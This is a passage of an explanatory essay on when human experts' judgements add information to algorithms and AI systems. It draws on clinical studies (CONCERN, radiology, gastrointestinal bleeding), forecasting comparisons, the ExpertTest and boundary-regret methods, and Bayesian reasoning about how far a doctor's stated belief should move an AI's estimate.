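Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how informative these traces are, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 kinds of laboratory test, they predicted patients' three-year survival from the test's result, from its timing, and from both. The timing included the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last such test. Every model also included the patient's age, sex and race.

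For 233 of the 272 tests, patients who had the test differed in survival from patients who didn't, whatever the result was. In 174 of the tests, the result or the timing improved on age, sex and race, and the timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of those. The white blood cell count, which can reveal infection or leukaemia, shows how large the differences can be:

| When the patient had the test | Result | Alive three years later |
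|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Too low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Too high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last one | Normal | 78.9% |
| A year or more after the last one | Too low | 97.4% |
| A year or more after the last one | Too high | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 am were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a test within a day unless something worries them.

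Expertise doesn't explain all of this pattern, though. Part of it arises because patients staying in hospital are more likely to have early morning tests. Agniel and colleagues also deliberately used very simple models, each with one kind of test and no diagnoses or drugs. The hour of a blood test would add less information to a model that already included a leukaemia diagnosis.

Nurses leave similar traces. They may notice that a patient is a little more confused than yesterday, or that blood pressure takes longer to recover after they turn the patient over. When such a change worries them, they check the patient more often and write more down. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called CONCERN that uses these habits to predict which patients will deteriorate. It counts how often nurses take measurements,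 whether they take them at unusual times, how often they add comments, and whether they withhold a scheduled drug. It ignores the values of the vital signs but searches the nurses' notes for topics such as chest pain and general concern.

The researchers put CONCERN into the same statistical model as two widely used warning scores based on vital signs. A high CONCERN score was associated with 6.7 times the risk of deterioration at any given moment, compared with a low one. For the vital-sign scores, the figures were 1.7 and 1.6. A high CONCERN score was also about as informative 48 hours before an event as the other scores were 6 hours before.

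The definition of "deterioration" somewhat favours CONCERN because it includes calls to the hospital's rapid response team, which nurses often make out of worry. CONCERN may therefore be partly using signs of nurses' worry to predict calls prompted by that worry. Death is a better test, and the researchers later ran a randomised trial with death as a main outcome.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) compared hospital units that showed staff their patients' CONCERN scores with units that provided usual care. It covered 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units in four American hospitals. Where staff saw the scores, patients' risk of dying at any given moment was 36% lower, and their stays were about 9% shorter. These patients were also 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, probably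 because staff acted on the warnings.

A 36% reduction is very large for a coloured icon on a screen, and the way the researchers counted deaths may explain some of it. They counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the patient's stay. They therefore left out patients who made an unplanned move to intensive care and died there, and more patients made that move in the units with the score. The trial also compared CONCERN with usual care, so it can't show whether a new alert built from vital signs would have done as well. The earlier statistical comparison is still the best evidence that nurses' behaviour adds information to vital signs.

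### Radiologists with more information

In the survival studies, a formula combined the human judgement with the data. The results are less encouraging when people do the combining themselves.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The experiment used 324 chest X-rays, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data. The radiologists estimated the probability of chest conditions from the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, and it had no access to the clinical history.

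The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, so it contained useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions made no difference to their accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. Highly confident predictions improved their accuracy, while uncertain ones reduced it.

More information shouldn't make anyone less accurate if they use it properly. Agarwal and colleagues found that a combination of two mistakes best fit the results. The radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two readings as independent evidence when both came largely from the same X-ray.

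To see why the second mistake matters, suppose half the patients in a group have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the probability at 70%, and an AI also estimates 70%. If the two estimates rested on independent evidence, each would multiply the odds by 7/3, and the probability would rise to about 84%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds very little and the answer should stay near 70%. In the researchers' model, treating shared evidence as independent can make the final answer worse than the radiologist's own, while giving the AI too little weight only loses some of the benefit.

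Practice may help. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, report that radiologists in one hospital system initially rejected 30% of the pulmonary embolisms an AI flagged, but 12% by the second year. Closer agreement with the AI doesn't necessarily mean better diagnosis.

The main weakness of the radiology experiment is its definition of a correct answer. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. "More accurate" therefore means closer to what those five thought. They report that their results hold under other ways of building the standard.

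When an emergency doctor tells an AI "I think this is a pulmonary embolism", part of that opinion probably comes from the chart the AI has already read. If the AI treats the opinion as entirely new evidence, it will count some of the chart twice.

### Human forecasts as evidence for AI forecasters

Forecasting allows a cleaner test, because the questions have definite answers and researchers can give a language model a human forecast as another piece of evidence. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) first compared the median forecast of 12 language models with that of a human crowd on 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, and found no clear difference. In a second study, models became more accurate when they could revise their answers after being told the human crowd's median forecast.

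Those models are long out of date, and 31 questions is a small sample. Newer evidence is more mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI forecasting system and tests whether its forecasts improve when a formula combines them with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

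On one set of questions, the AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, where lower is better. Adding the market price to the AI's forecast didn't help, as the mixture scored 0.079. The best mixture gave the market 14% of the weight, but the margin of error ran from 0 to 58%, so the market price may still have contained information the AI lacked. On a harder set, drawn from more heavily traded markets, the market was more accurate than the AI. The best mixture there gave the market about two thirds of the weight and was more accurate than either alone.

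Prediction markets still clearly outperformed ordinary language models in mid-2026. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of models had about twice the market's Brier score, even after allowing for the market's chance to keep updating. It attributes the difference from Schoenegger's result to the human opponents in each study. Schoenegger's crowd gave one-off answers with little at stake, much as the models did, while market traders choose questions they know about, bet repeatedly and react to each other. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that larger models and training on market data had narrowed the gap with the best human forecasters but not closed it. Newer models may have narrowed it further.

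A good market price is therefore still worth giving to an AI, at least on heavily traded questions. We can infer little from this about a single user who writes "I'd say 70%", because the price combines the knowledge of many people who lose money when they are wrong, whereas a lone user may have spent ten seconds on the question.

### What happens as models read more

The most convincing gains came when people had information the model lacked, such as observations of a patient in front of them or traders' local knowledge. In the survival studies, the human judgement was also a separate number, so its weight in a formula could be estimated from data. The radiologists also had useful extra information, but they had to combine it with the AI's predictions themselves, and on average they gained nothing from those predictions.

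Much of what people added in these studies was already written down somewhere. The clinical history in the radiology experiment consisted of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray. The image classifier couldn't use this information, but a current model that reads both text and images could. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that can partly pick up which tests doctors ordered and which they left out, so it benefits somewhat from the doctors' suspicions without anyone stating them.

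The human advantage will therefore probably shrink as models get access to more of the record. Turnbull's result also suggests this, since gut feeling added little once a detailed form had captured the child's symptoms. But none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would measure how much the same doctors' estimates add to a model given only structured data, then to one also given the notes, and then to one also given audio of the consultation.

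A model that heard the consultation might catch a parent saying that the child has never been like this before, but some of the information in the record exists only because people make the decisions about care. Rossetti, who led the work on CONCERN, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" of nurses. If a hospital let software decide when to check each patient, an extra check at 4 am would no longer indicate that a nurse was worried.

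## How can one test whether an expert knows something the data do not show?

In the survival studies, adding doctors' estimates to a formula improved its forecasts, but perhaps partly because the formula made poor use of its own data. A stricter test would show whether the doctors' judgement could improve even the best possible formula built on the same data.

Checking whether the expert or the algorithm is more accurate doesn't settle whether the expert knows something the data do not show. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented example to explain why.

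### Two experts with the same score

In the example, the outcome to predict is a sum of three parts:

Y = X + U + noise

Y can stand for how ill a patient will become, X for what the chart shows, and U for what only the doctor can see. X ranges from −2 to 2, U ranges from −1 to 1, and nobody can predict the noise.

The algorithm has access only to X and makes the best possible use of it. The expert sees both X and U but notices only whether each is positive or negative, scoring it as 1 or −1. The expert is also inconsistent, which adds random error to every prediction.

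The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Even the best rescaling of the expert's predictions reduces their error only to 1.92. But those predictions carry information about U that no algorithm could extract from X, and combining them with X could reduce the error to about 1.21. Someone who judged by accuracy alone would drop the expert and lose this improvement.

A second expert might ignore U and predict from the sign of X with the same inconsistency. This expert's average error would also be 2.67, but only the first expert's predictions could improve the algorithm's.

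### Swapping the predictions

Alur and colleagues test a precise hypothesis: given the features, the outcome is independent of the expert's prediction. In symbols, with Ŷ for the expert's prediction,

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

In a large group of patients with exactly the same chart, a doctor who knows nothing beyond the chart may still make different predictions out of tiredness or whim, but those differences can't correlate with who later becomes ill. If the patients who worried the doctor become ill more often than the others, the doctor must have used something outside the chart.

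The researchers' procedure, ExpertTest, has four steps:

1. Pair up the cases with the most similar features, starting with the closest pair, until there are as many pairs as you want.
2. Calculate the expert's loss on these cases. The loss is a measure of total error, such as the number of wrong predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions, so that each patient gets the one meant for the other. Then recalculate the loss. Do all of this many times, for instance 1,000.
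4. Count how often the swapped predictions did better than the real ones, breaking ties at random. That share is, near enough, the p-value, which is the probability that an expert with no private information would do this well by luck.

Suppose two patients have identical charts, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor knows only the chart, the opposite decisions were just as likely. If the real decisions do better than almost every version in which decisions are swapped within such pairs, luck becomes a poor explanation, and the researchers reject the hypothesis that the doctor knows only the chart.

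The test doesn't require building a rival algorithm or working out how the expert thinks. In simulations of the invented example, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, it detected the first expert's private information 94% of the time. When the researchers included U among the features, leaving the expert with no private information, the test gave a false alarm 3% of the time.

### Bleeding patients at three hospitals

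Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. To help decide, doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse.

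The researchers treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one.

| Rule for admission | Share of all patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share admitted, of those with a bad outcome | Share sent home, of those without |
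|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's decision | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than either rule, largely because they would rather admit too many patients than miss one who was bleeding badly. A cut-off at 1 caught nearly as many bad outcomes with fewer needless admissions. A hospital manager who saw only this table might well base admissions on the score alone.

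ExpertTest gave a different picture. Swapping two decisions changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted exactly one patient of the pair and exactly one had a bad outcome. Only those pairs count, and in each of them the doctors admitted either the right patient or the wrong one. The two patients in a pair were identical on all nine facts, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row:

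| Pairs compared | Pairs that counted | Pairs where doctors admitted the right patient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

Getting 5 out of 6 right is no more remarkable than getting five heads in six coin tosses. But with 1,000 identical pairs, the doctors chose correctly in 42 of the 44 that counted, when guessing would have given about 22. That result is far too lopsided to be luck, even though the evidence comes from these 44 pairs rather than from all 3,617 patients.

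Rounding in the score doesn't account for most of the result. The score rounds off its measurements, so two patients can have the same score even when a doctor can see that one has a lower blood count. The researchers therefore also matched patients on the exact readings. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, the doctors admitted the right patient 36 times and the wrong one 6 times.

A more serious problem is that the doctor's decision can affect whether a patient counts as having a bad outcome. Patients in hospital count if they have an urgent procedure, while patients sent home count only if they die or come back to the same hospital system with more bleeding. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the one in hospital has a procedure and the one sent home recovers without it or goes to a different hospital. Only the first counts as having a bad outcome, so the doctor will appear to have known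 which was sicker.

Alur and colleagues argue that this matters less here than usual. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, normally decided on the procedure, and the researchers could see most patients who came back. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so 42 to 2 probably makes the doctors look somewhat better than they were.

A full medical record also contains much more than the nine facts, and may well show whether someone takes blood thinners. The study is good evidence that doctors knew something beyond the score's inputs, but not that they knew something beyond the record.

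### False alarms and missed experts

The test depends on the cases in each pair being very similar. If two paired patients have different charts, a doctor's predictions for them may differ because of the charts alone, and the test will wrongly count that as evidence of private information. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert with no private information, using 500 cases with three features each. When they forced all 500 cases into pairs, many of the pairs were poor matches, and the test gave a false alarm every time.

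This limits the procedure's use with modern AI. Many patients can share the same nine rounded facts, but no two have the same forty pages of notes. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure doesn't suit data with very many features.

A failure to reject the hypothesis is weak evidence that the expert has nothing to add, especially in a small sample. In another simulation, each pair contained two patients with identical features, only one of whom became ill. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the test to detect their extra knowledge in 80% of attempts. With 150 pairs, about 60% was enough. The test also can't detect private information that doesn't affect the expert's predictions. For example, a doctor may know a great deal about their patients but admit all of them, in which case swapping the decisions within a pair changes nothing.

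ExpertTest will also miss a doctor who has no private information but reads charts exceptionally well, because such a doctor reads two identical charts the same way. The doctor could still improve the answers of an AI that reads charts less well, so a negative result doesn't mean that an AI should ignore the doctor's opinion.

The test also assumes that the expert's judgement doesn't change the outcome. That is reasonable for a weather forecaster but not for someone whose job is to help. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to college advisers at Georgia State University, using records of 5,269 meetings with students. They looked for actions, such as sending a student to a careers adviser, that were linked to later grades or to staying enrolled after allowing for the data an algorithm would have, and found five kinds. The advisers' notes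 also mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances that weren't in the data.

That link would appear if advisers used what students told them to choose the right help, but it would also appear if an action helped everyone who received it, even if advisers picked those students at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of past decisions alone can't establish that experts targeted their actions well.

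### Cases an algorithm can't tell apart

Even when ExpertTest finds private information, it doesn't show which patients the doctors know more about. A sample of 2,893 of the bleeding patients had 669 different combinations of the nine facts, and most combinations had only a handful of patients. Testing the doctors separately on each combination would produce many false alarms and miss most of the real effects.

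Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get round this by using larger groups. The patients in a group needn't be identical. It is enough that no algorithm from some chosen family can predict which of them will have the outcome. The researchers call such a group *indistinguishable*, and define it by a condition that must hold within the group for every algorithm f in the family:

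|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number, so the condition means that the algorithms' predictions are almost unrelated to the outcome within the group. The predictions may still help distinguish between groups, for example by separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Once the cases are in such groups, the method is simple. In each group, fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's prediction. If the expert knows nothing useful about that group, the line is flat and the method ignores the expert. If the expert does know something, the line slopes and the method uses it. The researchers prove that, within each group,

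error using the expert ≤ error of any algorithm in the family − 4 × Cov(Ŷ, Y)² + 2α

The more closely the expert's predictions follow the outcomes, the larger the guaranteed improvement.

The choice of algorithm family determines what kind of expertise the method can find. If the family contains only simple algorithms, a doctor who reads the chart better than they do will count as adding information, even if the doctor has seen nothing else. This differs from ExpertTest and is often more useful, because a hospital that can only run simple algorithms has good reason to want the doctor's opinion whether the doctor has seen something beyond the chart or only reads the chart better.

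The researchers' main example is about this kind of skill. They compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information. Overall, they did about as well as the algorithms. But in a group of 148 X-rays, nearly 30% of the total, every algorithm predicted that every patient had the condition. The radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in that group who didn't have it.

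Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed all eight algorithms on these X-rays. That is true on their measure, a form of correlation that is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer, but much less clear if you count correct answers. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so always saying yes would have been right 106 times. Two of the radiologists were right 107 times and the third only 97 times, because they cleared some ill patients along with healthy ones. Their answers contained information that the algorithms lacked, but simply replacing the algorithms' answers with theirs would have gained almost nothing.

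In a second example, people looked at photographs of groups who had just tried an escape room and guessed whether each group had escaped. An algorithm that used 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Yet the human guesses still helped predict the outcome within every set of photographs that the algorithm couldn't separate further, perhaps because people noticed who looked pleased.

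Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the method to the bleeding patients again. They used a family of short decision trees to reduce the 669 combinations to 7 groups. Within those groups, the doctors' decisions still tended to match the outcomes. But when the researchers used the decisions to predict outcomes for 724 new patients, the average squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could have been due to chance.

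The doctors' input was more useful in some groups than others. The researchers describe one policy that leaves the decision to the doctor in a single group and automates the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who had no bad outcome, the share admitted fell from 77% to 54%. But the policy admitted only 97.4% of the patients who did have one, compared with 99.7% for the doctors and the minimum of 99% in guidelines. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to send home someone who is bleeding.

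### Knowledge that changes nothing

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) argues that these tests measure the wrong thing, because a doctor's opinion can be informative without changing the best action. A hospital benefits from a better probability only if someone acts differently because of it.

Suppose treating a patient who has a disease is worth 5, leaving a healthy patient untreated is worth 1, and either mistake is worth 0. If the chance of disease is p, treating is worth 5p on average and not treating is worth 1 − p. Treating is therefore better when p is above 1/6, or about 17%.

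An AI puts the chance at 10%, so it recommends no treatment. Then a doctor gives an opinion. If that raises the chance to 15%, no treatment is worth 0.85 and treatment is worth 0.75, so the recommendation stays the same and the opinion was worth nothing. If the chance rises to 25%, no treatment is worth 0.75 and treatment is worth 1.25, so keeping the original recommendation would lose 0.5.

This cost is the *boundary regret*, so called because it is above zero only when the opinion pushes the probability across the boundary between two actions:

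boundary regret = value of the best action after the opinion − value of the original action after the opinion

Shah and colleagues prove that the value of asking for an opinion equals the average boundary regret over everything the person might say. Suppose one doctor's opinion moves the AI's estimate from 10% to either 5% or 15%, with equal probability. The opinion is informative, but asking for it is worth nothing because neither estimate would change the decision. A second doctor raises the alarm about one patient in five, which moves the estimate to 25%, and otherwise moves it to about 6%. The boundary regret is 0.5 when this doctor raises the alarm and zero otherwise, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1/5, or 0.1 per patient.

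The researchers then tried this on real chest X-rays, using an AI classifier and five radiologists who each checked for five conditions. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, they estimated how much the radiologist's opinion improved the AI's prediction and how much boundary regret it produced. They did this under three reward schemes, keeping the classifier, the radiologists and the X-rays the same:

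| Value of correct treatment / correct non-treatment | Treat if the chance is above | Average correlation between information and boundary regret | Strongest disagreements where the opinion was worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1/2 | +0.48 | 11% |
| 5 / 1 | 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| 1 / 5 | 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

The last column covers the tenth of cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagreed most. When both correct decisions were valued equally, the radiologist's opinion in these cases usually had some value. When treatment required a probability above 5/6, it almost never did, because few opinions could move the probability across such a high threshold. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's opinion had no value for any X-ray.

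Correlations of −0.05 and −0.11 are close to zero, so Shah and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the correlation as reversing between schemes. The third figure also comes from only the seven combinations that had any boundary regret. In a larger check, with six classifiers and eight radiologists, the middle figure was +0.20. The finding that holds up is that the same opinions can be valuable under one set of costs and nearly worthless under another.

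Boundary regret is also easy to misestimate, because the researchers have to estimate both the AI's belief and how the opinion should change it. When they distorted the AI's odds by a factor of about 2.7 in one simulation, the method found value in around half of the cases where there was none.

The argument also assumes a fixed list of actions and a decision made immediately after the opinion. Often the doctor can wait for another test, and an opinion that would not change the decision now may change it once the result arrives. Suppose the doctor's opinion raises the chance of disease from 10% to 15%, which is too low to justify treatment. A weak test result then multiplies the odds of disease by 1.5. With the opinion, the chance rises from 15% to 21%, and treatment becomes the better choice. Without the opinion, it would rise only from 10% to 14%, and the patient would still go untreated.

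A chatbot often gives its answer to someone who then decides what to do, and it may not know how that person would weigh a missed disease against a needless treatment. Raising the estimated probability of disease from 10% to 15% would change the decision of someone who treats above 12%, but not of someone who treats above 17%. An AI that reports probabilities to many people therefore has more reason to use informative opinions than an AI that makes one fixed decision.

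*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also defines the value of a signal as how much it could improve the decisions a person or AI already makes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar definition but warns that people may give a signal too much or too little weight. All these measures give the most that an opinion could contribute, and people can fall far short of that, as did the radiologists who gained nothing on average from an accurate AI.

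### From past cases to one doctor's opinion

Suppose a hospital tests its emergency doctors on past cases and finds strong evidence that they have private information about pulmonary embolisms. One of them then types, "I think this is a pulmonary embolism." The AI has a reason to take this opinion seriously, but the test result covers the doctors as a group. Some of them may add nothing, much as most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. Few doctors will have seen enough similar patients for the hospital to test them individually.

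The p-value also doesn't measure how much the AI should change its estimate. In a very large sample, the p-value can be tiny even when the doctor's opinion adds little information. To weigh the opinion, the AI would need to know how often doctors suspect an embolism when there is one and how often they suspect one when there isn't.

Past decisions may also be a poor guide to how informative typed remarks are. The doctors in the bleeding study were deciding whether to admit someone, and they would have to answer for a mistake. A doctor can type a suspicion into a chatbot before examining the patient, just to see what comes back. To learn how informative such remarks are, the hospital has to test them directly.

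A test could match patients using the AI's own prediction as the only feature. The AI would record its probability before seeing the doctor's opinion, and the hospital would later add the patient's outcome. Researchers could then pair patients to whom the AI had given the same probability and swap the doctors' opinions between them. Close pairs would be easy to find, even with long charts, because each patient would have only one number to match. Alur and colleagues did something similar when they matched bleeding patients on the Glasgow-Blatchford score alone. Among 1,000 pairs, the doctors admitted the right patient 36 times and the wrong one 3 times.

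A positive result would mean the doctors' opinions add information missing from this particular AI's output, either because the doctors have private information or because they read the chart better. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, since a better model's output might already include what the doctors used to add.

Today's doctor might also give a reason, such as "her left calf is swollen". The AI can then weigh the swelling directly. The record of past cases matters most when the doctor gives no reason, because the AI then has little else to use in deciding how much to trust the opinion.

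## How far should a stated belief move an AI's answer?

How far the words "I think this is a pulmonary embolism" should move an AI depends on two rates: how often the doctor says this about patients who have an embolism, and how often about patients who don't. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the doctor's report, and Bayes' rule then gives the new answer:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

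The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Since the AI has already read the chart, every term has to be conditional on the chart. With E for embolism, R for the doctor's report and C for the chart:

P(E | R, C) / P(not E | R, C) = [P(E | C) / P(not E | C)] × [P(R | E, C) / P(R | not E, C)]

Suppose a patient's chart alone gives a 20% chance of embolism. Among patients with charts like this one, the doctor says "embolism" for about 60% of those who have one and 15% of those who don't. The first rate is four times the second, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 1 and the AI's answer becomes 50%. Counting patients gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such patients, the doctor says "embolism" for 120 of the 200 who have one and 120 of the 800 who don't, so half of those 240 patients have one.

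The AI also has to lower its estimate when the doctor considers an embolism and doesn't suspect one. The ratio is then 40 ÷ 85, and the estimate falls to about 11%. An AI that raised its estimate when the doctor suspected an embolism, but never lowered it when the doctor didn't, would overestimate the average risk across the 1,000 patients.

The same sentence deserves a different answer if the rates behind it are different:

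| Who is speaking | Says "embolism" when there is one | Says it when there isn't | Ratio | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor, about patients with such charts | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| The doctor, about all patients (the wrong rates to use) | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Someone who only restates the chart | Any rate | The same rate | 1 | 20% |
| Either the doctor or a novice | 45% | 22.5% | 2 | 33% |
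| A doctor who often exaggerates to get a scan | 80% | 57.5% | 1.4 | 26% |

### Counting the chart twice

A hospital is more likely to know how accurate its doctors are across all patients than on one kind of chart. But the overall rates usually make a doctor's opinion look more informative than it is. Many patients without an embolism have charts that make one very unlikely, and many patients with one show the classic signs. The doctor is rarely wrong about either group, which improves the overall record. The AI has already used the chart to reach 20%, so if it uses the overall rates to weigh the doctor's opinion, it counts the chart twice and ends up at 67% instead of 50%.

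In the extreme case, the doctor has looked only at the chart, and the AI reads it just as well. Among patients with the same chart, the doctor is no more likely to say "embolism" about those who have one than about those who don't. The AI's answer should therefore stay at 20%, even if the doctor has an excellent overall record. Clemen (1985), in *Extraneous expert information*, calls a source "extraneous" when a decision maker can tell in advance that nothing it reports will change their beliefs. Clemen illustrates this with experts whose information overlaps.

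### When the speaker could be anyone

Suppose the AI can't tell whether it is hearing from this doctor or from a novice who says "embolism" for 30% of such patients, whether or not they have one. If the two are equally likely, the AI should expect the report for 45% of patients who have an embolism, halfway between 60% and 30%, and for 22.5% of those who don't. The ratio is 2, so the probability of an embolism is 33%.

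Averaging the answers for the doctor (50%) and the novice (20%) would give 35%, which is slightly too high because the report is also evidence about who is speaking. The novice says "embolism" for 30% of such patients and the doctor for only 24%, so hearing the word makes it a little more likely that the speaker is the novice. The error grows if the novice says it more often. With a novice who says it for 90% of patients, the right answer is 26%, but averaging would still give 35%.

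The likelihood ratio depends on how a speaker's mistakes are distributed as well as how often they are right. Take someone who gets half their answers right on questions with ten options. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, they choose any particular wrong one less than 6% of the time, and their choice favours that option over any other by a ratio of 9. But if nearly all their mistakes fall on one tempting wrong option, they choose it about as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so their choice is little evidence that it is right. The same problem can arise in tests that plant the most plausible wrong answer, as Shapira and colleagues did. If real users tend to choose that option by mistake, their belief in it is weak evidence.

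### Experts who share information

Decision analysts have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first theory of using experts wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. *Combining Expert Judgments*, a later paper in the same framework, derived a simple rule for a well-calibrated expert, in which you multiply the expert's probability by your own and rescale so that the total is 1.

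The rule can go badly wrong if people apply it mechanically. Suppose the AI and the doctor both estimate a 20% chance of an embolism, only because both know that 20% of such patients have one. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for an embolism and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 against, which rescales to 6%, far below the 20% that both estimated.

*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* identifies the underlying problem as the rule's failure to allow for dependence between the decision maker's assessment and the expert's. Calibrating the expert properly would account for this dependence, but it requires the complicated likelihood estimates that Morris had hoped to avoid.

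If the AI's estimate is 20% and the doctor's is 70%, the right answer depends on what the doctor has seen. If the doctor read the same chart, weighed it correctly and then examined the patient, the doctor's 70% already takes into account everything behind the AI's 20%, so the AI should adopt 70%. The multiplication rule would give 37% and a plain average 45%. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how to combine opinions that depend on each other because the experts share information.

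Overlap also matters when several people agree. Suppose three doctors have each written "embolism" in the notes, and each report alone would have a ratio of 4. If they reached their opinions independently, given the chart, the three ratios multiply to 64 and the answer is 94%. If two of them copied the first, only one ratio counts and the answer is still 50%.

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* gives a method for combining dependent sources and finds that the result is quite sensitive to how dependent they are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and often surprisingly few. In the simplest case, n people make equally accurate estimates, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. Together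 they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, two people are worth 1.3 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. No number of them is worth more than 2.

Repeating an opinion usually adds much less evidence than stating it the first time. If the doctor types "I'm telling you, it's an embolism" after the AI disagrees, the second message is new evidence only if the doctor would be more likely to insist when right than when wrong. That may be slightly true, since someone who was guessing may give up sooner, but stubborn people insist either way.

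### Is evidence of evidence evidence?

So far the AI has treated the doctor's opinion as a sign that the doctor has some evidence of an embolism. Philosophers have argued over whether such a sign is always evidence itself.

In 2007 the philosopher Richard Feldman argued that "evidence of evidence is evidence". Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, quote one of his examples, in which one detective has evidence against a suspect called Lefty and another has evidence against Righty. Each then learns that the other has evidence against a different suspect. Neither has seen the other's file, but Feldman thinks both should suspend judgement.

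*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson, 2011) gives a counterexample with playing cards. Someone draws a card at random, and John knows which card it is. You learn only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John knows it to be the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and being the ace of spades would prove that the card is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace is still 1 in 13, so you have gained evidence that John has evidence for an ace without gaining any evidence for an ace yourself.

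Similarly, suppose the doctor checks the legs of some patients and not others, for reasons unrelated to embolism, and types only "I've checked her legs." The AI should now think it more likely that the doctor has seen a swollen calf, which would be evidence for an embolism, but also more likely that the doctor has seen two normal legs, which would be evidence against one. Overall, the sentence shouldn't move the answer.

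Feldman's defenders have tried to say exactly when the slogan holds. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, proves a version with an added condition. Let R be the report, G the claim that the speaker has good evidence, and E the claim in question. If R makes G more likely and G makes E more likely, then R makes E more likely, provided that

P(E | G, R) ≥ P(E | G) and P(E | not G, R) ≥ P(E | not G)

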